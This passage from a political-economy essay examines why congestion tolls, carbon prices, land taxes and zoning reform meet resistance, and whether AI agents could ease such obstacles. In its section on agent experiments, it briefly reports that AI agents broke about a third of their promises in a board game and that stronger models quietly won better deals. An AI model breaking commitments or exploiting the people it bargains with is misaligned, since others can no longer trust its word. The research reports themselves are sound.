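The change in the city fits Fernandez and Rodrik's model, in which people oppose a reform until they discover that it helps them. But the pollsters also changed the question. In December they asked whether voters supported the governor's plan to bring back a $9 toll, and in March they asked whether the toll should stay or go (NY1, 2025). Some of the change may therefore come from people who prefer to keep whatever already exists. Experience with the toll also had not persuaded everyone. In the suburbs,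 where more people have to pay, voters in March still wanted to end it by 48% to 30%, and the statewide gain in support shrank between May and June (Siena College, 2025).

Six weeks after the toll began, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy tried to cancel the federal approval. He argued that the pilot program did not cover a toll that left many drivers without a free route, and that this toll was mainly meant to raise money for transit. He later threatened to withhold approvals and funds for other projects in the city. On March 3, 2026, Judge Lewis Liman ruled that the cancellation was unlawful but declined to block future attempts. Four months later, a federal appeals court rejected a separate challenge from two suburban counties, which had called the toll discriminatory, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To End NYC's Congestion Pricing*.

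The federal government appealed Liman's ruling in June, and the appeal was still pending in November 2026. *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King* (Colon, 2026), published on a site that supports the toll, reports the government's argument that an agency has inherent power to revoke its earlier approvals. If the court agrees, New York will face a severe commitment problem. The state is spending billions of dollars in reliance on toll revenue, and any future administration could end the toll by revoking its approval.

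### Pricing carbon

In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou argued for taxing activities that harm other people. Alberts (2022), in *The Disregarded Economist*, dates the carbon tax itself to 1973, when the engineer David Gordon Wilson proposed charging large companies for their emissions. In January 2019 the Wall Street Journal published the Economists' Statement on Carbon Dividends, which called for a steadily rising carbon tax, equal payments to all Americans and a charge on imports from countries with weaker policies. More than 3,500 American economists eventually signed, including every living former chair of the Federal Reserve. Congress still hasn't adopted a national carbon price.

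Carbon pricing came closest to national adoption in the US with the Waxman-Markey bill. Rode and Meng estimate that the bill had a 58% chance of failing with the lobbying and a 45% chance without it. Given that it failed, there is a more than three-quarters chance that it would have failed anyway, so their estimate doesn't support Alberts's conclusion that lobbying was probably the deciding factor.

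Voters in Washington State have decided three times on a carbon price, which gives better evidence about the obstacles:

| Year | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Tax carbon and cut other taxes | Rejected, 59% to 41% |
| 2018 | Charge for carbon and spend the money on environmental projects | Rejected, 57% to 43% |
| 2024 | Repeal the state's new limit on emissions | Rejected, 62% to 38% |

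The 2016 tax was close to what economists usually recommend. Some environmental and labor groups refused to support it because they wanted the state to spend the money on clean energy and on poorer communities. They understood the policy, so this was a disagreement about values. The 2018 version met many of their demands, but a campaign led by oil companies spent about $31 million against it. It still did slightly better than the 2016 tax, which had faced a far smaller campaign.

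In 2021 the state legislature acted without a public vote. It set a falling limit on emissions and required large polluters to buy permits, starting in 2023. Opponents forced a vote on repeal in 2024 and lost badly. As in New York City, voters kept a policy that they might well have refused to introduce. Familiarity with the policy may not be the only reason, because its supporters also outspent their opponents.

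Canada moved in the opposite direction. In 2019 the federal government began charging for carbon in fuel, at C$20 a tonne, in provinces without a strong enough carbon policy. The price had risen to C$80 by 2024, when a family of four in Ontario received a basic rebate of C$1,120 a year. The Conservative Party promised to "axe the tax". In 2023 the government weakened its case for the charge by exempting home heating oil for three years. Mark Carney became prime minister in March 2025 and immediately cut the consumer charge to zero from April 1, just before an election.

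Carney kept the separate carbon price for industry. If lobbying alone explained the decision, we would expect the opposite, since large companies are much better organized than households. But the industrial system also costs companies much less than the price per tonne suggests. Suppose a factory emits 100,000 tonnes and its industry's standard allows it 90,000 free. At C$100 a tonne, it pays C$1 million instead of C$10 million, yet it still saves C$100 for every tonne it cuts. China's two prices for grain worked in the same way. The consumer rebate, by contrast, arrived separately from the charge people saw at the gas station.

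Several other carbon prices have lasted a long time. Sweden has taxed carbon since 1991, and the European Union has limited emissions from power stations and factories since 2005. In 2025, California extended its permit system to 2045. The EU won industry's acceptance partly by giving companies many free permits. Pricing household fuel has been harder, and in late 2025 negotiators agreed to delay a new EU permit system for heating and road fuel until 2028.

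In 2024, Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues reviewed evaluations of 21 carbon prices and found that most had cut emissions, typically by 5% to 21% in their early years. This is good evidence that economists were right that carbon prices reduce emissions. But most of the prices were well below what economists would recommend, and the politically durable ones often survive because of exemptions that economists dislike.

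### Taxing land and allowing more homes

Henry George argued in *Progress and Poverty* (1879) that governments should tax the value of land and leave buildings alone. A tax on buildings discourages people from building, but a tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land. Suppose two city lots are worth $20,000 each. One has a building worth $180,000, and the other is a parking lot. A 5% property tax collects $10,000 from the first owner and $1,000 from the second. If the city cuts the rate on buildings to 3% and raises the rate on land to 14%, it still collects $11,000, but the first owner pays $8,200 and the second pays $2,800. The parking lot's owner now has a stronger reason to build something or sell.

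George nearly turned the idea into a political movement. He ran for mayor of New York in 1886 and came second, ahead of Theodore Roosevelt. Economists who agree on little else have since praised land taxes, and Milton Friedman called a tax on the unimproved value of land the least bad tax. But a land tax would hurt current landowners because land prices would fall, as property prices would under the COST.

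In 2023 Detroit's mayor, Mike Duggan, proposed taxing land more heavily and buildings less. Many of the city's empty lots were held by people waiting for prices to rise. The city calculated that 97% of homeowners would pay less, saving 17% on average. The plan needed a state law and then a vote by Detroit's residents. Its supporters couldn't find a majority in the Michigan House that autumn, and the bills expired at the end of 2024.

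Land speculators had a reason to fight the plan, but ordinary residents also had good reason to doubt it. After the 2008 housing crash, Detroit had overvalued many homes and overcharged their owners by an estimated $600 million. An overcharged family might believe the new formula was better and still expect the city to apply it badly. Neither an economics lesson nor a limit on lobbying would remove that distrust of the tax office.

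Such distrust can end a land tax long after it has passed, as it did in Pittsburgh. The city taxed land more heavily than buildings from 1913 and widened the gap around 1980. Construction then rose sharply while it fell in many similar cities, though a shortage of offices probably explains much of the boom. In 2001 new official valuations suddenly raised many landowners' bills, and the angry response led the city to go back to taxing land and buildings at the same rate. Land usually sells together with the building on it, so assessors have to estimate the land's value separately, and owners can easily dispute the estimate.

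Efforts to loosen building rules have made more progress. A national commission criticized restrictive zoning (local limits on what people may build and where) as early as 1968. In the early 2000s, Edward Glaeser and Joseph Gyourko showed that homes in some American cities sold for far more than they cost to build, and blamed limits on construction. Most opponents of looser rules are homeowners, who attend local hearings and vote in local elections. Many worry about traffic, crowding and the value of their houses. The people who would move into new apartments often live elsewhere and can't vote in those elections.

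Many voters also misunderstand the housing market. In surveys by Clayton Nall, Christopher Elmendorf and Stan Oklobdzija, 30% to 40% of people in American cities and suburbs thought a large increase in their region's housing would raise prices. Someone who believes this could oppose new apartments while wanting cheaper homes.

State laws can overcome a collective action problem between towns. Suppose ten suburbs would all benefit if each allowed 1,000 new apartments, because rents would fall across the region. Each would still prefer that the apartments go in the other nine. A state law can require all ten to allow them, and state legislators also represent people who are looking for a home. In 2019 Oregon required its larger cities to allow duplexes and other small multi-family buildings. Montana and Washington passed similar laws in 2023, and in 2025 Texas limited large cities' power to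 require big lots in new subdivisions.

Passing such laws can take a lot of bargaining, as it did in California. A 2021 law let many homeowners divide their lots or build a duplex, but few did so in its early years. In 2025 the state went further and allowed buildings of up to nine stories beside some train stations. Los Angeles's city council opposed the bill, and so did the construction unions until its sponsors added hiring rules for taller projects. Those rules may make some of the projects too expensive to build.

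The newest American laws are too recent to judge, so the best evidence comes from Auckland, New Zealand. In 2016 the city allowed denser housing on about three-quarters of its residential land. Ryan Greenaway-McGrevy and Peter Phillips estimated that this led to permits for about 22,000 extra homes over five years, or roughly 4% of the existing housing stock. This supports the claim that zoning restricts building, although not all permitted homes are built.

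### What held each reform back

| Reform | Main obstacle | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrum auctions | Broadcasters' rents and politicians' influence | Congress refused repeated requests, then exempted broadcasters |
| Congestion charging | Visible costs for drivers, and several governments with a veto | The 2024 pause was popular; city opinion improved after the start |
| Carbon pricing | Visible household costs, distrust and disputes over the revenue | Canada dropped the consumer charge and kept the industrial one |
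| Land value taxation | Losses to present owners and distrust of valuations | Detroit's bills stalled; Pittsburgh repealed its tax after new valuations |
| Looser building rules | Homeowners' local power, and towns leaving the building to others | State laws passed where local reform had stalled |

These cases can't show how often economists are right, since they were chosen partly because economists liked them and still do. A list of policies that economists regret supporting would look very different, and might include the sale of Russia's state companies. A fairer test would be to check the results of every policy that leading economists recommended in, say, 1960, including those that governments adopted quickly.

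A single case is also rarely enough to distinguish lobbying from sincere opposition. Interest groups, like the banks in Rodrik's example, say that their policy serves the public, and so do people who believe it. A legislator may vote against a toll to get a donation from a garage owner, to protect constituents who would have to pay, or because he or she thinks the toll is unfair, and the vote looks the same in each case. Comparing similar decisions, such as Washington State's votes of 2016 and 2018, gives better evidence.

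## Whether artificial intelligence removes the obstacles

If lobbying and failed bargains hold policy back, artificial intelligence should help policy less than it helps science. A mayor with a better idea still has to get it past the people who would lose from it. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama makes this argument about drinking water in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, a column from October 2025. An engineer at a leading AI company had predicted that AI would soon bring clean water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replied that people already know what a good municipal water system looks like.

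In Fukuyama's account, residents do not want to pay more for water, unionized workers do not want to lose their jobs to automation, business owners object to torn-up streets, and the finance minister has other priorities. In many cities, armed water mafias also buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, in *The Eras of Francis Fukuyama*, he gave Dhaka as an example, saying its government is too weak to enforce the law against these gangs.

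Fukuyama's column also repeated a doubt about whether AI could make truly original discoveries, though he said he could not judge it. AI systems have since made such discoveries in mathematics, and by the 2026 interview he expected the technology to be "completely transformative". His political argument does not depend on that doubt, and it is separate from his point that land, energy and materials would limit growth even in a perfectly governed country.

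Others have made similar arguments. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient whose doubts about the technology have dated badly, noted that London still pays Underground drivers nearly twice the national median wage, although the technology to automate at least some of their work has existed for decades. In *The artificial macroeconomist*, the economist Scott Sumner says he thinks the basic framework of his field has been mostly settled for nearly 300 years. He compares it to tic-tac-toe, which a superintelligence cannot play better than he can.

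Fukuyama says that cities lack "an implementation plan", but he concedes more than he seems to, because a plan for getting past opposition is also knowledge. Suppose a new water system would save residents $30 million and cost its workers $10 million in lost wages. A city that guaranteed those wages could win the workers over and still come out ahead. Software might find such a deal, but it could not make an armed gang accept one.

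AI could therefore ease some obstacles and leave others:

| Use of AI | What it could ease | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Informing voters and officials | Ignorance, and the cost of watching politicians | Disagreement over values, and distrust |
| Searching for designs that compensate losers | A shortage of workable ideas | Promises that nobody can enforce |
| Bargaining on people's behalf | The cost of organizing large groups | Free riding, broken promises and unequal power |

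### Informing voters and officials

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, hopes AI will give everyone what he calls "political superintelligence". In Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*, he proposes tools that would inform citizens and officials, and software delegates that would follow politics for people who lack the time. A delegate might monitor school board meetings, flag decisions that affect its owner and file comments on new regulations. He also wants rules to stop AI companies from controlling these delegates.

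Making information easier to get would not by itself give a selfish voter a reason to study policy. In the earlier tariff example, voting for the wrong policy cost her a twentieth of a cent on average. If AI cut the time she needed to study the tariff from ten hours to five minutes, and her time was worth $20 an hour, she would still spend $1.67 worth of time to save a twentieth of a cent. An AI delegate that did the reading unprompted would save her most of that time. But the voters Caplan describes, who enjoy their mistaken beliefs, could choose delegates that agreed with them.

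There is some evidence that better information improves government. Hall cites a study by James Snyder and David Strömberg, who found that closer newspaper coverage produced better-informed voters and harder-working legislators. The experiments on carbon taxes showed that a five-minute explanation can raise support for a policy. An AI system could tailor the explanation to each household, but many French respondents dismissed an estimate based on their own heating and driving.

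Hall's own tests show how much work remains. In Japan, AI models advised left-wing voters to support the Communist Party, apparently because the models could read the party's website but few established newspapers. When he used AI to recommend how shareholders should vote, its recommendations matched those of professional advisers quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording could flip them. He also asked a group of AI agents with different goals to govern themselves. Their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they got almost nothing done.

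Officials may gain more from AI's labor than from its advice. The American cities that dropped successful new messages already knew the messages worked. An AI agent could keep sending them if a manager approved it. But opponents can use AI too. The Gradient quotes a journalist's warning that a resident fighting a building project could use it to produce a 1,000-page objection in five minutes, and officials would then have to answer it.

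Hall accepts that intelligence cannot settle conflicts of values. He also warns that companies own the AI delegates, so a citizen could not be sure that her delegate would file a complaint against the company that made it. An AI company may publish principles, but it can rewrite them the next day. He suggests that companies promise to accept outside review if their competitors do the same. Hall discloses that he earns consulting income from Meta and a16z crypto, which both have a stake in how governments regulate technology.

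### Searching for a deal that losers would accept

If Rodrik is right that many reforms fail because they lack a politically workable design, AI could help by testing thousands of designs. In 2022 Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind tried something similar with a game where players started with unequal amounts of money and could pay into a common fund. An AI system learned how to divide the proceeds by predicting which rule people would vote for. Its rule reduced the initial inequality and penalized free riders, and a majority of new players preferred it to the alternatives they were offered.

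This is encouraging evidence that a computer can find a popular compromise. But the computer also made the payments, so no player had to trust a promise, and nobody had a privilege to defend outside the game. If a government offered license owners a pension for giving up their licenses, they would have a privilege to defend and would have to trust the government to keep paying.

AI might also forecast who would win and lose from a reform. That would help in Fernandez and Rodrik's tariff example, where uncertainty defeats a reform that most voters would gain from. But uncertainty can also help a beneficial reform pass, when its future losers expect to gain. An accurate forecast would turn those voters against the reform, which could then pass only if the winners credibly promised to compensate them.

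### Agents that bargain for people

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier expects AI to make bargaining so easy that private deals could replace many regulations. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. In one of his examples, a child with asthma lives on a street that delivery trucks use. The family's AI agent would announce a price for diesel fumes, and each truck's agent would pay it or choose another route. If a factory's owners wanted to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents could agree on a joint price almost instantly.

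In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues give a more cautious economic analysis. They expect AI agents to reduce the cost of finding partners, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that people keep them. Agents could also work out what people want in enough detail to make complicated market designs practical.

An AI agent could answer one objection to the COST by pricing hundreds of household possessions and updating the prices every day. It would not help the pensioner who cannot afford the tax on her true price. A buyer's agent could also search the register all day for owners who have set their prices too low.

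Lower costs can create new problems too. Shahidi and colleagues point out that when applying for a job takes no effort, applications flood employers and make good candidates harder to find. They also expect people who use several false identities to become harder to detect, which would make cheating in quadratic funding easier.

Krier also imagines a developer who wants to put up an ugly building in a residential neighborhood and has to pay every homeowner there to agree. To stop anyone from holding out for a huge sum, the homeowners would form a club, and each would privately tell the software the lowest payment she would accept. He argues that no one could gain by exaggerating, because everyone would receive the same payment if the deal went through.

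That depends on how the software sets the price. Suppose the building would earn the developer $300,000 and ten homeowners have to agree. Nine would accept $20,000 and the tenth would accept $24,000. If the price is the highest minimum, each homeowner receives $24,000. But the tenth could raise everyone's payment to $29,000 by claiming to need that much, which is the holdout problem again. The homeowners have no reason to lie if the developer names a price first and the software only checks whether all ten accept it. But the developer then has a reason to offer too little, so a worthwhile project may still fail. Myerson and Satterthwaite identified this problem, and faster negotiation does not remove it.

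Krier would also charge a fee, similar to the COST, on very high demands, and make any group that blocks a project pay for the harm to others. These rules could discourage holdouts, but a legislature would have to impose them, and homeowners who can now fight a building without paying for that harm would have a reason to object.

Free riding is a further difficulty. Agents could collect a cent from each of 100 million consumers at almost no cost, but an agent that served only its owner would let the others pay. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes this argument about companies that replace workers with AI and so reduce demand for one another's products. The companies might all gain if they agreed to automate less, but each would profit by breaking the agreement. The paper concludes that costless negotiation would not help unless something also changed each company's incentives.

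Krier acknowledges that people must first decide who holds each right, such as whether a resident has a right to quiet or her neighbor has a right to make noise. He notes that this choice affects who becomes richer, and that poor farmers may sell their rights cheaply because they need cash. He suggests giving people vouchers for agents and using equal votes for some community decisions. He also accepts Acemoglu's point that no outside authority can hold rulers to a bargain. He hopes public prices and automated audits would make it harder for rulers to cheat, but that works only where courts or voters can punish them.

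### Promises and power among AI agents

Experiments suggest that AI agents may handle commitment problems worse than people do when nobody enforces a deal. *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which a seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a machine for one buyer. The adaptation raises the machine's value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000 but is useless to anyone else. Once the seller has spent the money, the buyer can offer $1,000, and the seller will accept because the alternative is nothing. A seller who foresees this will not adapt the machine.

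Some games added a contract that let the buyer purchase the machine for $15,000. In the firm version, the buyer had to pay that price or not buy the machine, while in the renegotiable version the buyer could ignore that price and offer less. The table compares games between two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, with an earlier experiment on people.

| Contract | Human pairs in which the seller adapted | AI pairs in which the seller adapted |
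|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 0% |
| Renegotiable | 67.2% | 0% |
| Firm | 90.9% | 100% |

Human sellers partly relied on a contract that the buyer could escape, and many would have adapted the machine without a contract. The AI sellers adapted it only when the contract was firm, and their investment hardly changed when the researchers removed the instruction to maximize profit. However, the human results came from a different laboratory, and each game was a single deal, so the agents had no reputation to protect.

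*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested promises in a board game. Two agents had to cross a board of red and blue squares, paying a chip of the matching color for each move. One started with red chips and the other with blue, so they could promise to pay for some of each other's moves. Across six older models, agents failed to keep about a third of these promises, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% to 94%, depending on the model.

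When the agents could write contracts that the game enforced, their combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where one player could finish alone and the other needed help, contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. Enforceable contracts can therefore protect weaker parties, but a reform that shifts political power usually has nothing like the game to enforce its terms.

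Markets between agents also need other institutions. Imas and Krishnan gave each agent one good and had it try to trade for another. With eight to twelve agents, fewer than half the attempts to barter succeeded, and letting the agents write IOUs helped little. Every agent got what it wanted once the researchers added money and a central exchange.

AI agents of unequal ability could also add to the advantages of the rich. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel markets, some people had a stronger model than others. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, compared with a median price of $12. People rated the deals about equally fair whichever model had represented them, so those with the weaker one apparently did not notice their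 disadvantage. The volunteers were colleagues in a friendly market, and the gap might be wider between a tenant and a large landlord.

### Paying people for their data

*Radical Markets* included a proposal for sharing AI's profits. Technology companies collect what people write, photograph and click on, and use much of it to train AI. Users receive free services in return. Posner and Weyl wanted companies to treat this data as labor and pay for it according to how much it improved their products. Users could join data unions, which would check the quality of members' data, negotiate prices and organize strikes.

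The payments would have been small at first. Facebook's entire 2017 profit, about $16 billion, came to roughly $7.50 for each of its 2.1 billion users. Posner and Weyl expected the payments to grow as AI took over more of the economy.

Individual users have little power to demand payment because a company can easily do without any one of them. Suppose data from *n* people is worth

$100 million × *n* / (*n* + 10,000)

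to a company that now has a million users. If one user leaves, the company loses about $1. The table shows what it loses if many of them strike.

| Users on strike | Company's loss | Loss per striker |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1 million | $2 |
| 90% | $8 million | $9 |
| 99% | $49 million | $50 |
| 100% | $99 million | $99 |

A union would need nearly everyone to join before it could demand much. Members would also be tempted to abandon a strike. When 99% of users are withholding their data, one more person's data is worth about $2,500 to the company, so it could offer a striker far more than the union could win for her. Data that reveals something about several people weakens the union further, because the company can learn about a striker from her friends' data.

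Actual payments mostly follow bargaining power. In 2024 News Corp, which owns many newspapers, licensed its articles to OpenAI in a deal reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Google reportedly agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year, but the users who wrote the posts received none of it. Authors did better when the publisher HarperCollins licensed some of its books for AI training, as those who agreed could receive $2,500 a book.

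Companies also pay individuals for new data they cannot easily get elsewhere. In 2023, The Gradient cited an engineer who had bought examples of Socratic dialogue for up to $300 each. This is close to what Posner and Weyl wanted, but it pays specialists for new work, not the millions of people whose old posts trained the models.

The largest payment to individual writers came from a lawsuit. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 titles before legal fees. A class action overcomes the collective action problem by letting a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. But the judge had already ruled that training AI on lawfully purchased books was fair use, which requires no permission or payment. The settlement therefore compensated authors for piracy and did not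 establish a right to wages for data.

Technology may make smaller payments practical. Shahidi and colleagues describe a system from the internet company Cloudflare that lets website owners charge AI programs for reading their pages. The money again goes to whoever owns the site. So far, governments have done more to require disclosure than payment. Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and a California law with a similar aim took effect in January 2026. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed a "data dividend" for residents in 2019, but it did not become law.

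### AI companies as an interest group

AI companies are few, rich and strongly affected by regulation, so Olson's theory predicts that they will organize well. They have spent heavily on politics. In 2025 Meta reported about $26 million of federal lobbying, though much of that was on subjects other than AI. OpenAI and Anthropic reported roughly $3 million each, well above their totals for 2024.

Campaign spending has been larger. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, raised $125 million in 2025. Most of it came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife. Meta set up its own groups to influence state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

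As with the energy companies Kang studied, this spending could pay off even if it had very little effect. If a policy were worth $10 billion to the industry, spending $125 million would break even by raising the policy's chance of success by 1.25 percentage points. Fundraising totals do not show that the spending had this effect, and the older studies of campaign money are a reason to be cautious about assuming it did.

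The results in 2025 were mixed. Several technology companies and investors wanted a ban on enforcing state AI laws, and in May the House of Representatives passed one lasting ten years. Child-safety groups and state officials from both parties objected, and on July 1 the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. California then passed a law requiring large AI developers to publish their safety plans. New York did too, after its governor negotiated changes that brought its law closer to California's. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave opponents of those laws some of what they had failed to get from Congress.

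This pattern fits the view that lobbies do better away from public attention than in a well-publicized vote. It is weaker evidence that they are blocking policies everyone knows to be good, because specialists disagree about which AI rules would work, and a company may sincerely believe that fifty different state laws would do more harm than one national law. The industry was also divided, since Anthropic supported California's bill.

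In March 2025, OpenAI urged the White House to protect AI companies' freedom to train on copyrighted work, while publishers and artists' groups lobbied for payment. Ordinary users had written much of the training material, but no comparable organization represented them.
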